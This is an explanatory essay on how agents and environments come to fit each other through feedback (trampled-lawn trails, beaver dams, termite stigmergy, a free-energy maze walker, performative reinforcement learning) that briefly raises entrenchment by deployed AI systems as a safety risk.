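# How agents and environments come to fit each other through feedback, and the safety risks for advanced AI

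## What it means for an environment to come to fit an agent

An agent that keeps acting in one place changes that place, and the change can make the same actions work better the next time. For example, when a few people cut across a park lawn, they thin the grass where they walk. The bare strip becomes easier to see and walk on than the grass around it, so more people follow it. Trampling studies have found that about fifteen passages can be enough to leave a distinct trail. Eventually the park has an unplanned path that even first-time visitors take without thinking. Evolutionary biologists, computer scientists and AI-safety researchers all study processes of this kind, mostly under different names.

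A walker crosses a lawn diagonally to reach a gate on the far side and flattens some grass. The next day, the same walker or a different one sees a faint line. The line makes the diagonal slightly more inviting, so the walker takes it and flattens more grass, which completes one turn of the loop. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* calls such a pedestrian an "active walker", one who leaves markings on the ground and whose behaviour those markings then influence.

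An *agent* is a system that observes and acts, and whose actions affect what it observes later. It may be an organism, a program or an organisation. This deliberately wide definition includes even a thermostat, since switching on the heater changes its next temperature reading. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or its observations depend on, including people and other agents. In biology, *Individualised niches* (Krüger, Anaya-Rojas and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts an animal's social surroundings as part of its niche, along with its physical ones. A *trace* is a change an action makes to the environment that lasts long enough to affect later actions.

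*Fit* is how well the agent's behaviour or predictions work in its environment, and the term means little without a stated measure. For the walker, the measure might be minutes saved. Biologists often count offspring, but *How Individualized Niches Arise* (Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues, 2022) lists several stand-ins, including food intake, body condition and how well camouflage works. The same behaviour can fit well by one measure and badly by another, as when a muddy shortcut saves the walker time but ruins their shoes.

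*Inertia* is how much action or experience it takes to change an environment's state or an agent's beliefs. Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, give an equation for park lawns that makes the idea concrete. Let $G$ be how comfortable the ground is to walk on at some spot. Their version tracks the position of every pedestrian; for a steady stream of $n$ footsteps per unit of time it reduces to

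$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{G_0 - G}{T} + I\,n\left(1 - \frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

The first term is regrowth, which pulls the ground back towards its natural state $G_0$. The second is wear: each footstep adds an amount $I$, and adds less as the ground approaches the best state a trail can reach, $G_{\max}$. Ground with a small $I$ has high inertia, because it takes many feet to mark it. $T$ is the durability of the trace. If everyone stops using the path, it loses about 63% of its remaining advantage over the untouched lawn in every period of length $T$. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the level at which wear and regrowth balance:

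$$G^* = \frac{G_0 + I\,n\,T}{1 + I\,n\,T/G_{\max}}$$

Traffic, softness and durability affect the path only through their product, so a few walkers can maintain as good a path on slow-growing turf as a crowd can on turf that recovers quickly. Agents have inertia too. Someone who has taken the paved route for ten years may pass the shortcut many times before trying it.

*Entrenchment* occurs when an agent's repeated actions change its environment so that the same behaviour works better and becomes harder to displace. Suppose walkers have worn a path across a lawn, and a second diagonal would be a little shorter. The new route is still rough turf, so they keep to the firm ground of the old one. In simulations by Helbing and colleagues, pedestrians at first walked straight to their destinations, then drifted onto existing trails because that was easier than clearing new ones. Busy trails drew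 more traffic, and neglected ones grew over. A single simulated agent can also wear a path for itself in much the same way.

### Learning, altering and moving

An agent may do better in its surroundings than it used to because it has learned, because the environment has changed, or because it has moved to a place that already suited it. Trappes and colleagues call these niche conformance, niche construction and niche choice. Conformance covers any adjustment of the organism's own traits, including growth, as when some water fleas develop spines and helmets because the risk of predators is high. Birds construct niches when they build nests. Azure sand grasshoppers use niche choice, camouflaging themselves by choosing where to sit. Darker individuals prefer darker ground, and those that researchers painted dark preferred dark ground whatever their natural colour.

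Real cases mix the three. For example, individual oystercatchers specialise in hard or soft prey and then grow bills suited to that prey. Trappes and colleagues point out that, among social animals, an observer often cannot tell whether one animal changed its behaviour first and its companions responded, or the reverse.

In principle, we could separate an agent's learning from changes in its environment by placing a newcomer in the altered environment and the experienced agent in an unaltered one. If the newcomer does well at once, the improvement comes from the environment, and if the experienced agent does well, it comes from what the agent learned. By this test, the park shortcut is mostly a change in the lawn rather than in the people who walk across it. The difference matters in practice because retraining or replacing an agent removes what it learned but leaves its changes to the environment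 in place.

### Beavers, earthworms and termites

In biology, niche construction means organisms altering their surroundings in ways that affect their own development or evolution. The biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term in 1988. Many biologists, and a University of St Andrews guide to the subject, also count migration and habitat choice as niche construction. Trappes and colleagues use the term more narrowly, which is more convenient for studying traces, since an animal that moves away may leave none.

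A beaver dam creates a lake and changes the flow of the river, the cycling of nutrients and the plants along the banks. Beavers then live and breed in these altered surroundings, so the dam affects natural selection on many of their other traits. Earthworms descend from freshwater worms and have kept a freshwater physiology. They produce large quantities of dilute urine, which should dry them out on land. They survive because they work the soil so that they can draw water from it more easily, and so the fit between worm and soil comes largely from the worms' changes to the soil.

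Such changes can outlast the organisms that made them. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, so their young inherit a lake as well as genes. Biologists call this *ecological inheritance*, in which earlier organisms change the environment and therefore the selection pressures on later generations. An orb spider's web is too short-lived to be inherited in this way.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin expressed the idea in two pairs of equations, where $O$ is the organism and $E$ is the environment. In both pairs, the organism's change depends on the organism and the environment, $dO/dt = f(O, E)$. In the first pair, which represents the view he opposed, the environment changes independently of the organism, $dE/dt = g(E)$. In the second, which represents his own view, the environment's change also depends on the organism, $dE/dt = g(O, E)$. The first pair is unfair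 to biologists if read literally, because they have long modelled competition for resources and the coevolution of species. The University of St Andrews guide acknowledges that the equations can mislead on this point and that Lewontin never meant to deny such work. Nobody disputes that niche construction happens. The dispute is over whether it counts as an evolutionary process in its own right, and nothing about entrenchment depends on the answer.

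Termites coordinate through traces, a process called *stigmergy*. The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959 to explain how insects with no view of the whole could build a mound several metres high. Each termite adds a scent to the pellet of soil it carries and tends to drop the pellet where the scent is already strong, so a small heap attracts more pellets and grows. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* reduces the mechanism to two steps: an action leaves a mark, and perceiving the mark, whoever left it, prompts a further action.

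Stigmergy can involve a single agent. Sims's *Traces of thinking* describes a solitary wasp, *Abispa ephippium*, for which each finished stage of the nest triggers the next stage of building. If someone makes a hole in the side when the nest is nearly finished, the wasp builds a complete new nest on top of the old one instead of patching it, because a nest with a hole matches no stage in the sequence. The wasp also shows that stigmergy can occur without entrenchment. Its traces move it on from one task to another, whereas an ant that follows a scent trail to food and adds scent on the way home strengthens the behaviour it has just performed.

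### Plans, side effects and harm

An agent can change its environment in a patterned, lasting way without representing the change at all. A landscape gardener who paves a shortcut intends to make a path, but the people who wore the shortcut into the ground were just trying to reach a gate. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) states that pedestrians do not cooperate to build an efficient trail system and that each of them marks the ground unintentionally.

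A change to an environment can have a function even if nobody plans it. Termite mounds regulate temperature and humidity, and natural selection shaped the behaviour that builds them, although no termite has a picture of the mound. Other changes are by-products, such as the tonnes of soil that desert snails of the genus *Euchondrus* produce by eating lichens growing inside rock. Richard Dawkins objected in 2004 that "niche construction" covers both kinds of change, and wanted the term used only for engineering that benefits the engineer. Defenders of the broad term reply that by-products can affect later evolution just as much. The defenders have the better case for the study of entrenchment, because an action's effect on the environment doesn't depend on its purpose. Walking wears down grass whether or not the walker means to make a path.

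Even an agent that plans can fail to notice its own influence on its environment. The essay *Feedback is central to agency* describes a self-driving car that simulates the next few seconds of traffic, picks a plan and carries it out. Other drivers react to the car, so carrying out the plan changes the traffic the car was trying to predict. If the simulation assumes that other drivers won't react, the car will keep mistaking the effects of its own behaviour for facts about the road.

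An organism can also harm itself by altering its surroundings. Its waste can degrade the place it lives in, and mathematical models show that niche construction can spread genes that standard theory would expect selection to remove. For reasons like these, Trappes and colleagues define their three mechanisms as changing an organism's match with its environment, whether or not the match improves.

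A stable outcome is also not necessarily a good one. A state is stable if the agent and environment return to it after a small disturbance. For example, a path might still bend around a puddle that dried up years ago. Walkers keep to the bend because the ground there is firm, and their feet keep it firm, so small disturbances will not straighten the path. Other stable outcomes may well be good. In the trail model, realistic settings produce a network somewhere between direct routes for everyone and the shortest network that joins all the entrances. Helbing and colleagues conjecture that this network is a sensible compromise between comfort and length.

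What is good for the agent may also be bad for others. Dominant female meerkats attack pregnant subordinates and drive them out of the group for a time, and the stress makes miscarriages more likely. The dominant female has improved her social environment, as measured by her own offspring, but made it worse for the subordinates.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out

The usual model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, makes all this easy to miss. The model, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, and a rule $R(s, a)$ for the reward. A policy $\pi$ specifies the agent's action in each state, and learning means searching for the policy that collects the most reward. The agent's actions constantly change the state,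 but $P$ and $R$ stay the same whatever policy it follows. This resembles the picture Lewontin objected to, except that the environment's rules are fixed rather than its state.

The limitation comes partly from what the designer leaves out of the state. If the state included the wear on every square metre of lawn, a fixed rule would describe how the path grows. Designers tend to omit such slow variables, often because including them would make the state enormous, and the wear then appears as an unexplained change in the rules. Many training simulators also restart after each attempt, which erases any trace the agent has left.

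*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops the assumption that both rules are fixed and lets them depend on the policy in use, written as $P_\pi$ and $R_\pi$. Each policy is then evaluated in the environment that it brings about. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most work in the field still ignores the effect of a deployed policy on its environment.

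Research on changing environments only partly fills the gap. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates passive change, which happens whatever the agent does, from active change, which the agent may influence. Winter is a passive change in the park, while wear is an active one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) observes that work on changing environments typically assumes passive change. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that settings with both kinds of change are less common in the literature, though it considers them the most representative of many real applications.

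Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the habit to an assumption in most theories of rational action that the agent stands outside its environment. They illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game that is a fixed function from his button presses to the pictures he sees. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, where her own choices are among the facts about it.

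Advanced AI systems in wide use would be in Emmy's position, and much of their environment would consist of people and institutions. These people and institutions could come to fit the systems' behaviour in ways that harm people, whether or not anyone intended it, and the harm might be noticed too late to reverse the change.

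## A simulated walker that wears a path through a maze

In the trail model of Helbing and colleagues, the lawn changes but the pedestrians learn nothing lasting about it. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) instead simulated a walker that learns the layout of a maze while its footsteps alter that layout. The experimenters can set how quickly the walker changes its beliefs and how quickly its footsteps change the maze, so they can compare a fast learner in a maze that hardly changes with a slow learner in a maze that changes easily. The work is a proof of principle and uses no data from real walkers.

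### The maze and the walker

The maze is an 8 × 8 grid of squares. The walker starts in the bottom left corner, and its target is in the top left corner. Each trial lasts 16 moves, and on each move the walker goes up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It always knows which square it is on, but it has to step on a square to find out whether that square is open or closed.

The walker can cross closed squares, which are more like long grass than walls, but it has strong preferences for open ground and for reaching the target. It plans only one move ahead. At every step it rules out squares it believes are nearly unreachable over open ground, and among the rest it favours those with the easiest access to the target. It also tends to visit squares it is unsure about.

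In a maze that never changes, a quick learner needs about four trials to find a good route. On the first trial, it heads straight for the target and then looks around nearby. On the second, it avoids the squares it found closed. On the third, it finds the shortest open route but still detours to inspect squares it is unsure about. From the fourth trial on, it keeps to that route. This ordinary learning is the baseline for comparison with cases where the maze can change too.

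### Free energy as a measure of fit

Bruineberg and colleagues measure fit by *variational free energy*, a quantity from statistics. One of the paper's co-authors, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, argues that living things persist by keeping this quantity low, a theory called the free-energy principle.

The idea builds on *surprisal*, $-\ln P(o)$, which is large when an agent's model gave a low probability to the observation $o$ that the agent then made. If the walker thinks a square is open with probability 0.8, finding it open has a surprisal of 0.22 and finding it closed has a surprisal of 1.61. To calculate surprisal exactly, an agent would have to add up the probability of its observation over every state the world might be in, which is usually far too much work. Free energy is a substitute that the agent can calculate:

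$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid o)\,\big] - \ln P(o)$$

Here $Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs about everything it cannot observe directly, and $P(\cdot \mid o)$ for the beliefs it would hold if it reasoned perfectly from the same model and observations. The first term measures the gap between the two and is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. An agent can lower its free energy by improving its beliefs, which narrows the gap, or by acting to get observations that are likely under its model.

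The model's probabilities include preferences as well as forecasts. A human body works best at about 37 °C, so the theory treats 37 °C as expected and 41 °C as very surprising. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of someone in a shower that is too hot. An agent that only wanted accurate beliefs would stop once it had concluded that the water was too hot. The bather also turns the tap until the sensations match what the model treats as normal. Bruineberg and colleagues compare such an agent to a crooked scientist who changes the world until it confirms the theory.

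The walker chooses its moves by estimating the free energy they will lead to. The estimate is the sum of how far the likely observations would differ from the preferred ones and how uncertain the walker is about what it would see. The uncertainty term makes the walker explore.

Low free energy means that an agent mostly observes what it predicted and prefers. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (Ramstead, Constant and colleagues, 2019) describes free energy as the "disattunement" between an organism and its niche. Because free energy depends on the agent's own model, it can rank walkers differently than travel time does. A walker on a long route with no surprises could have lower free energy than a walker on a short route whose squares keep changing.

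### Two sets of counts

For every square, the simulation stores two pairs of numbers, known as concentration parameters, which behave like counts. The walker's pair gives its belief about the square: its open count divided by the total is the probability it assigns to finding the square open. The maze's pair works in the same way but gives the true probability that the square will appear open. Each time the walker visits a square, both pairs change:

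$$\text{walker:}\quad a_{\text{seen}} \leftarrow a_{\text{seen}} + 1 \qquad\qquad \text{maze:}\quad e_{\text{open}} \leftarrow e_{\text{open}} + 1$$

The walker adds one to its count for whichever outcome it saw, open or closed. The maze adds one to its "open" count either way, so each visit makes the square more likely to be open next time.

Larger starting counts slow change, because one more count makes less difference to a larger total. In a simplified version, a square that starts with a closed count of $c$ and an open count of zero is open with probability $n/(n+c)$ after $n$ visits. Four visits bring that probability to 0.8 if $c = 1$, but only to 0.2 if $c = 16$. The same arithmetic applies to the walker's beliefs. Suppose the walker starts with equal counts for a square being open and closed, then finds it closed. Its belief that the square is open drops from 0.5 to 0.1 if the starting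 counts were 1/8 each, but only to 0.4 if they were 2 each.

Combining the two halves shows how a path begins. Suppose the stubborn walker, with starting counts of 2, crosses a soft square ($c = 1$) once on each of four trials, and sees the square before its footstep takes effect. Its chances of finding the square open are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. On average it sees "open" about twice in the four visits, so its belief ends up close to 0.5, where it began, while the true probability has risen to 0.8. On a rigid square ($c = 16$), the same walker would nearly always see "closed", and its belief would fall to about 0.3. A quick learner's belief drops to 0.1 after its first visit to the soft square, so it has good reason to stay away and does not find out that the square is now open half the time.

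Bruineberg and colleagues report their starting counts inconsistently. The maze starts with counts of either 1/8 or 1024 in the text, but 1 or 16 in the figure captions. The stubborn walker's starting counts are 2 in some places and 4 in others. These differences matter most for the rigid maze. The longest runs had 32 trials of 16 moves, or 512 moves. With a closed count of 1024, spending all 512 moves on one square would raise its chance of being open to only a third, so the maze is practically fixed. With a closed count of 16, visiting a square once per trial would raise its chance to two thirds by the end. The "rigid" maze in the figures therefore changes slowly, and a walker that kept returning to the same squares could still wear a path through it. The contrasts between fast and slow are more reliable than the exact numbers in the results.

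The maze model, unlike the lawn equation, has no regrowth. The rule that Bruineberg and colleagues explain in the text only adds to the open count, so a path stays open forever even if nobody uses it. One of their tables also lists a subtracted term, which they don't explain.

### Four pairings after four trials

Each side can have high or low inertia, which gives four combinations. By the fourth trial they had led to four different outcomes:

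| | Soft maze | Rigid maze |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick learner** | Opens up a shortcut but never uses it | Learns the existing open route and keeps to it |
| **Stubborn walker** | Wears a clear new path to the target | Fails to learn an open route |

The clearest path came from the stubborn walker in the soft maze. Like the others, this walker began by heading straight for the target over closed squares. A few encounters with closed squares barely changed its beliefs, so it took the same line again, and each crossing made the squares more open. By the time it had enough evidence to conclude that they were closed, they no longer were. Its beliefs did not include the fact that its own steps were making a path. The result looks like entrenchment in its simplest form, though Bruineberg and colleagues did not test how hard the path would be to displace, for instance by opening a better route elsewhere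 and checking whether the walker switched.

In the rigid maze, the same persistence did not get the walker to its target. After four trials, it had inferred that the squares on its direct line were closed. It then tried a parallel line, found that closed too, and settled on an open square short of the target. According to one figure caption, however, a path had begun to emerge in this case as well, which would make sense if the closed count was 16 rather than 1024.

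The quick learner gained nothing from the soft maze. Its first crossing opened some of the squares on the direct line, which made a more efficient route available. But the walker had concluded from one look that those squares were closed and never checked them again, so its route over the four trials was identical to the one it took in the rigid maze. The trace it left would have helped a newcomer, which would set off along the direct line and have a fair chance of finding it open. An environment can therefore become better suited to an agent's goal without changing the agent's behaviour, if the agent has stopped checking for changes.

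### Fit over 32 trials

Bruineberg and colleagues also followed four simulations, one for each combination, over 32 trials. Free energy fluctuated from trial to trial before becoming fairly steady, which they describe as the agent and environment getting to know each other. This supports the paper's main idea that the lowest free energy is a property of the agent and environment together. On this view, the process ends at a stable point of the joint system, where the agent need not have adapted perfectly to a fixed world.

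The ranking of the four pairs is awkward for a paper about the benefits of niche construction. The best fit belonged to the quick learner in the rigid maze, where the environment changed least. That walker soon learned a layout that stayed put, and it had few surprises afterwards. The quick learner in the soft maze did worse. Its fit dropped sharply in the early trials before recovering, because its own footsteps kept changing the maze it was trying to predict. Even at the end it expected to be mildly surprised. (In discussing these longer runs, Bruineberg and colleagues write that this walker quickly carves out a shortcut, and they do not say how that squares with its ignoring the shortcut over the first four trials.)

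The stubborn walker, by contrast, did better in the soft maze, where its fit improved slowly but steadily as it wore its path and then learned that the path was there. In the rigid maze it never got an unambiguous shortcut and stayed mildly surprised. So a changeable environment helped the slow learner and hurt the agent that could have learned a fixed layout quickly. Later work has sometimes reported only the benefit. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020), for example, cites the simulation as evidence that organisms reduce uncertainty more efficiently when they reshape their surroundings to mirror their own models, although this was true only of the stubborn walker.

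The ranking also depends on using free energy as the measure. Surprises raise free energy, and a maze that changes as the walker moves through it produces many of them. Someone who cared about reaching the target quickly might prefer the shortcut despite the surprises, but the reported results don't include the number of steps taken or closed squares crossed. The paper's other performance measure is computing time, which rose with experience in all four cases as the walker's model became more precise, though Bruineberg and colleagues call their observations about computing time anecdotal.

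They also describe a comparison that would have separated what the walker had learned from how the maze had changed. It involves switching off both the learning and the softening, then scoring each of the four walkers in each of the four mazes. A quick learner could then be tested on a stubborn walker's path, and vice versa. However, the results they discuss are the averages over time for the original pairs.

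### The claim that the environment learns

The two update rules are almost the same, so Bruineberg and colleagues write that the environment infers or remembers the walker's expectations in the same way as the walker infers or remembers the layout. In *A variational approach to niche construction*, Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2018) generalize this to the claim that a niche learns about the organisms that live in it.

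Their argument divides the world into an agent's internal states, the external states of its environment, and a layer between them made up of what the agent senses and does. In statistics, this layer is called a *Markov blanket* if the inside and the outside affect each other only through it. The pattern of dependencies stays the same if we swap the labels, so that the outside becomes the inside and the agent's actions become the environment's sensations. Constant and colleagues conclude that if we can mathematically describe the agent as inferring its environment, we must also be able to describe the environment as inferring the agent. They also give what they call a heuristic proof that the free energy of both sides is lowest when the two synchronize, and they work it through for the simplest case, in which each side exactly mirrors the other.

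Their illustration is a pair of simulated songbirds, each of which counts as the other's environment. The birds have identical models of birdsong but different starting expectations, and their songs drift apart unless they can hear each other, in which case they synchronise. In a second run, one bird held more precise beliefs about the song, and the other learned from it. Constant and colleagues also describe wild bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil, whose young learn to crack palm nuts at sites where adults have left hammer stones, bits of shell and oily residue. These traces last for years, and young monkeys need them to acquire the skill because watching adults is not enough.

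The songbirds are a convincing case of mutual learning, but only because each bird's environment is another learner. The capuchin sites show that an altered place can help a newcomer learn, but not that the place itself learns.

The maze also falls short of learning. The walker's counts can be wrong about a square and corrected by further observations, but the maze's counts can't be wrong because they determine how often the square is open. If we treat an open square as an "expectation" that the walker will come back, then the unused shortcut is a mistaken expectation that nothing can ever correct, because a square's counts change only when the walker visits it. Bruineberg and colleagues concede part of this, noting that their environment merely reacts, forms no expectations about the walker and does not try to lure it into particular behaviour.

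The improvement in the maze is also an assumption of the model, because the experimenters wrote the rule that visits open squares. They could as easily have added each visit to the closed count, to represent feet churning a wet path into mud. The environment would have "learned" about the walker just as well, but the stubborn walker would have ruined its own route. The free-energy mathematics gives no reason to prefer the first rule, so we cannot learn from the simulation whether environments generally change in their inhabitants' favour. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has so far dealt only with positive feedback, and that tests against real ecological data are still to come.

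Two further simplifications limit how far the results apply to other agents. The walker's preferences stay fixed, whereas animals and people can come to like what they are used to. The walker also doesn't know that its steps change the maze. Bruineberg and colleagues left that knowledge out on purpose because they wanted to see whether a path would appear without a plan, and a walker that had it would plan the best route and then carve it.

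One of their plots shows the walker's beliefs and the state of the maze on the same two axes, which capture 98% of the variation. Both trails end at a single point because the plot measures each side's distance from its own final state, so the shared endpoint does not show that agent and environment converged. The directions of travel are more informative. When the walker and the maze both changed quickly, they came to move in the same direction. When the walker was stubborn, they did not, even in the soft maze, where the clearest path had formed. A well-worn path is therefore poor evidence that an agent's beliefs and its surroundings have come to match.

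### Disputes about the formalism

Other researchers doubt that the free-energy principle applies to real organisms. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and Tschantz, 2021) checked the principle's requirements in very simple linear systems with weak connections and random noise. Even these systems often failed to meet the requirements, and those that met them needed a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. This is a serious problem for the relabelling argument, which works by exchanging perception and action. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that brains violate the blanket condition, because X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses.

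Bruineberg later led a critique, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021), which argues that researchers have confused a feature of their models with a feature of the world. A Markov blanket began as a tool for working out which variables in a statistical model are relevant to which others, but some writers now treat it as a physical boundary, like a cell membrane. In a knee-jerk reflex, for example, a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine. The standard recipe for finding a blanket includes all the other causes of a variable's effects, so it places the hammer in the boundary between the patient and the world. The critique also mentions the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, which researchers have successfully described as minimising free energy.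 If the description fits a governor, we learn very little about the lawn from the fact that it fits the lawn too.

Defenders of the theory have replied to this criticism. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a modelling tool, but they see a continuum between treating a Markov blanket as a useful description and treating it as a real feature. Ramstead and colleagues address a separate objection, that groups and societies may be too short-lived or too loosely bounded for the formalism to describe. They answer that niches help to hold such groups together, and they extend the theory from cells to whole societies.

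The path in the maze does not depend on which side of this debate is right. It needs a walker that persists and ground that softens, and Helbing and colleagues produced trails from similar ingredients without mentioning free energy. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* does not object to toy models that show how an idea could play out in a simplified system, and the maze works well as one. The maze is most useful for putting the inertia of an agent and the inertia of its surroundings on the same scale, so that we can vary one while holding the other fixed.

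Bruineberg and colleagues suggest extending their simulation to an environment made up of other agents. They expect that a stubborn agent would carry on despite contrary evidence and force the more flexible ones to adapt to it. The songbird with the more precise beliefs did something like this to its partner. People dealing with a stubborn agent form expectations about it and change their habits to suit, so an environment made up of people can literally learn.

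## Organisms and learning agents that make their surroundings more predictable

In the maze simulation, the quick learner did best when the maze hardly changed, because what it had learned stayed true. An agent in an environment that changes more can keep tracking the changes or act to slow them down. For example, a forager can search for food again every day, or store food in one spot so that it knows where to find it the next day.

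### When slowing the world pays better than tracking it

*Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2023) compares the two options in a very small model. Food is more likely to appear on one side, left or right, and the better side occasionally switches. The agent divides its bets between the sides and does best when the split matches the true odds.

Four factors affect how well the agent does. *Bias* is how strongly the food favours one side. In the main example, the better side has it about 60% of the time. *Stability* is how long a bias lasts, which averages $\tau_E$ time steps. *Precision* is how accurately the agent senses the current odds. *Feedback* is how much the agent's behaviour changes the rate of switching.

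Without feedback, the agent can only track its environment. At each step it blends a noisy new reading with its old estimate, and the weight on the old estimate determines the length of its memory, $\tau_m$. If the memory is too short, noise distorts the agent's bets, and if it is too long, the agent keeps betting on the left well after the food has moved to the right. Lee and colleagues balance the loss from acting on stale information after each switch, which grows as $\tau_m^2/\tau_E$, where $\tau_E$ is the timescale on which the environment changes, against the gain from averaging out noise, which grows as $\log \tau_m$. The best memory length is then proportional to $\sqrt{\tau_E}$. If the environment changes 100 times more slowly, the agent needs a memory only ten times as long and its average mismatch falls to about a tenth, which gives an agent a reason to slow its surroundings.

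Feedback lets it do so. The chance $q$ that the better side switches at the next step is

$$q = \frac{1}{\tau_E}\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{v^2}{(h - h_E)^2 + v^2}\right)$$

Here $h_E$ is the true bias, $h$ is the agent's estimate of it, and $v$ is how close the two must be for the agent to have much effect. A negative $\alpha$ makes the agent a stabiliser, and a positive one makes it a destabiliser. Suppose a bias normally lasts five steps, so the chance of a switch is 0.2 per step. With $\alpha = -0.95$, a stabiliser with an exact estimate cuts that chance to 0.01, so the bias lasts 100 steps on average. With $v = 0.1$, a stabiliser that still expects the food on the wrong side cuts it only to 0.19.

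The agent therefore has to learn where the food is before it can keep the food there, and keeping the food there makes its location easier to learn. This loop resembles entrenchment, but Lee and colleagues built it into the model, much as the maze's designers wrote the rule that footsteps open squares. The formula doesn't explain how a well-informed agent keeps its surroundings from changing.

Stabilising also has to be worth its price. Lee and colleagues add up the agent's average mismatch $\bar{D}$ and three costs:

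$$\mathcal{D} = \bar{D} + \mu\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\tau_m}\right) + \chi\,G + \kappa\,\log_2 \tau_c$$

The weights $\mu$, $\chi$ and $\kappa$ determine how much each penalty matters. The last term is the penalty for precise senses, where $\tau_c$ is precision. $G$ is the penalty for stabilising, and it grows with the gap between the natural and altered switching rates. In the example above, cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.01 would add a penalty of 0.62 bits, multiplied by $\chi$. The memory term is less intuitive because it falls as memory gets longer, from 1 bit for a memory of one step to 0.14 bits for ten. It represents the burden of keeping up with many different states in a short time, which is smaller when the world changes more slowly.

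From this, Lee and colleagues predict that organisms will evolve to stabilise their surroundings when neural tissue uses a lot of energy, the environment is variable and there are many states worth encoding. The prediction about variable environments follows fairly directly, since mismatch is greatest where things change fast. The prediction about neural tissue is less certain, because the total above leaves out the energy used to maintain memory. They estimate separately, from the relations between animals' body size, brain size and lifespan, that this energy use rises as the environment slows. They also contradict themselves about $\mu$, writing in the main text that a high value protects stabilisers from destabilisers, but in a figure caption that it favours destabilisers. The formula supports the main text, because stabilisers can use longer memories.

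Free riders are another obstacle. A calmer environment also helps those who did nothing to calm it, so stabilisers lose out unless they can keep the benefit to themselves. Animals sometimes do this by hiding their food stores or leaving scents that rivals can't detect. The model includes the assumption that only stabilisers gain from the slower-changing environment.

Some agents do better by making the world less predictable for others. With $\alpha = +0.95$, a well-matched agent raises the chance of a switch from 0.2 to 0.39. A weak army does something similar when it chooses at random which battles to skip. Lee and colleagues also mention the GameStop episode, in which Reddit users helped drive up the video-game retailer's share price, at the expense of hedge funds that had bet on a fall. They write that other powerful hedge funds are thought to have manipulated the Reddit users to hurt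 these competitors, but they cite only one source for this claim and do not fit the model to the episode.

### Changes that later generations inherit

Ecological inheritance, as when young beavers inherit a lake, can redirect natural selection or delay its effects. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, modelled a population in which one gene affects how much the organisms alter a resource. The amount of the resource then determines which version of a second gene natural selection favours. The same three researchers later replaced the first gene with a learned behaviour, in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (2001). When the behaviour adds to the resource, the amount $R$ in generation $t$ is

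$$R_t = k_1 R_{t-1} + k_2 x_t + k_3$$

where $x_t$ is the share of the population that builds. The constant $k_1$ is the proportion of the resource that survives from one generation to the next, $k_2$ is the effect of building, and $k_3$ is renewal from outside. $R$ runs from 0 to 1, and the resource favours one version of the second gene above 0.5 and the other version below it.

Suppose that $k_1$ is 0.9, $k_2$ is 0.1 and the resource has no outside source. If everyone starts building when there is none of the resource, it takes seven generations to pass 0.5, so selection still favours the gene suited to scarcity for the first six. If everyone stops building once the resource is plentiful, selection favours the gene suited to plenty for another six generations. Laland (2006) calls a delayed response to selection *inertia*, a narrower sense than the one that applies to lawns and walkers.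 The paper uses *momentum* for evolution that continues after selection has stopped.

In the 1999 model, niche construction could also maintain a stable mixture of gene versions where standard theory predicts that only one would persist, or eliminate a mixture that would otherwise last. Even small amounts of niche construction could make a significant difference.

The 2001 paper gives a human example. Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams. Water collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in the water, and malaria became a stronger force of selection. The farmers had unintentionally created conditions that favoured the sickle-cell allele among their descendants, because carrying one copy of it protects against malaria.

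Inherited changes can also make an environment harder to live in. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates populations in a row of niches. Each niche has a state that determines how many individuals it can support. Every individual that reproduces there raises or lowers the state by an amount set by its genes, and half of the accumulated change carries over to the next generation. Individuals also inherit a preferred state, a tolerance for other states and a mutation rate, so the population can evolve to cope with the changes.

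The population went extinct in all ten runs with a single niche, five times after pushing the state up and five times after pushing it down. Its changes to the niche accumulated faster than it could adapt. Extinctions fell to four runs in ten with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. These counts contradict Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's statement in their discussion that populations go extinct only when there is one niche. Extra niches helped because a population could leave a niche it had spoiled and return once the damage had faded. In one run with 100 niches, the population moved back and forth many times before it died out.

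Nisioti and Moulin-Frier conclude that niche construction stays bounded even though their model has no explicit penalty for it. However, the model imposes some of that bound directly, because it caps each individual's effect and the population size, and halves old changes every generation. The single-niche result is more informative. Many individuals in this model alter a shared environment and can destabilise it together, whereas Lee and colleagues' stabiliser always slows its environment.

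### An artificial agent that seeks familiar states

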